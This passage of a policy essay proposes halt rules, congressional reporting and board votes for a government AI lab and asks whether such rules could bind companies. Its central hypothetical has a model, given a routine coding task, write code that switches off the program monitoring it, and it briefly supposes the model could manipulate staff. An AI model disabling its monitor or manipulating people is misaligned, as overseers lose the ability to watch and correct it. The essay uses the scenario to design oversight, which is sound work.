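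The director could still use the channel to protect herself. If she sent the committees 500 routine reports a month, they could easily miss the important one, and after an accident she could truthfully say she had told Congress. The lab should report only long halts, changes to stop rules and dissents that a panel has rejected, and the committees would need a few advisers with security clearances who understood the reports. Congress could also forbid the lab to withhold test results. The House intelligence committee has approved a similar ban on hiding financial information from the intelligence committees, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Sharing this information would let more people know the lab's secrets, and some would have political reasons to leak them.

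### Two weeks before the president's speech

Suppose the president has promised to present the lab's new model in his State of the Union address in two weeks. An engineer gives the model an ordinary programming task, and it writes code that switches off the program monitoring it. Nobody knew it could do this. The lab's list of dangerous capabilities includes escaping from a test computer but not disabling a monitor.

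In a lab without these measures, her manager might ask her to repeat the test after the speech, and neither would have broken a rule. The table shows what would happen in a lab with the measures. The halt and the first-day reports follow Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, but the notice to Congress and the three-day limit go beyond it.

| When | Who acts | Duty | Grounds for blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10 am | Engineer | Ask the duty officer for a halt | Leaving the model running |
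| Within minutes | Duty officer | Stop the model without debating the request | Refusing or stalling |
| By 11 am | Engineer's team | Send the evidence to the audit and risk teams | Leaving something out |
| By Monday evening | Audit and risk teams | Tell the director, the board, the White House and the committees | Holding the report back |
| By Thursday | Board | Vote on whether to extend the halt, and sign the reasons | Resuming without a safety case |

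The duty officer would have no other contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The director could argue for a quick restart but not order one. The president could order a halt, but only the board could end it.

If the manager talks the engineer out of asking for a halt, the speech may go well and no one may be hurt. But the audit team checks the lab's automatic logs every week and sees that the monitor stopped. The manager then loses his job for keeping quiet about a danger, even though it did no harm. This is the most important difference from an ordinary agency, where he would probably have been blamed only after a disaster.

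The alarm may also be false. Suppose that after three weeks, the technical authority finds that the monitor had a bug and would have crashed anyway. The president has had to present an older model and is furious. If the director punishes the engineer, the next engineer will wait before raising an alarm, so the law has to protect her even when she was wrong. The director could make this easier by always having an older model ready to show.

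If the danger is real, the president may try to get rid of the board. Suppose restarting the model takes four votes on a five-seat board, and the president fires two members who voted no. If the law requires four-fifths of the remaining members, three votes are now enough. If it requires four votes however many seats are empty, the model stays off until the Senate confirms a replacement. The nuclear safety board lost much of its power when it lost its members, but vacancies on this board would prolong the halt. Senators who disliked the project could exploit that by refusing to confirm anyone.

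No rule can stop a president who orders the duty officer to restart the model. But the committees would already know about the halt, so he would have to give the order openly and take the blame if the restart went wrong. A president who cared more about the speech might accept that risk.

### Could the same rules bind private companies?

Most of these measures don't require government ownership. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain ways to shut down their advanced systems, although having a way to stop a model doesn't oblige a company to use it.

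According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would also require developers of the most capable models to write risk plans, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviewers. In September, its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined bill might reach the House floor in December. A related provision in the original package would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI, so a weak federal version could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

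An outside investigator could study a company as easily as a state lab, and both of the proposed boards would cover companies. A route to Congress would be simpler to set up at a company than at a state lab, since most company work isn't classified. Independent engineers are harder to arrange at a company, because it pays its own safety staff and would prefer lenient reviewers if it could choose them. The government could assign the reviewers instead.

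Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single government project would have the clear advantage of being able to set one limit for stopping without the risk that a less careful American rival would ignore it. A law binding every American company would do the same. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests requiring private projects to get a central body's approval before they train much more capable models. It also warns that the government could later abandon the checks inside a single project, since they would be matters of policy, and that fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct.

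A state lab would still be easier to stop in one respect. A company could fight a suspension in court for months, while the director of a government lab would have to obey her superiors the same day. She would also have to obey an order to restart, unless Congress had given that decision to someone else.
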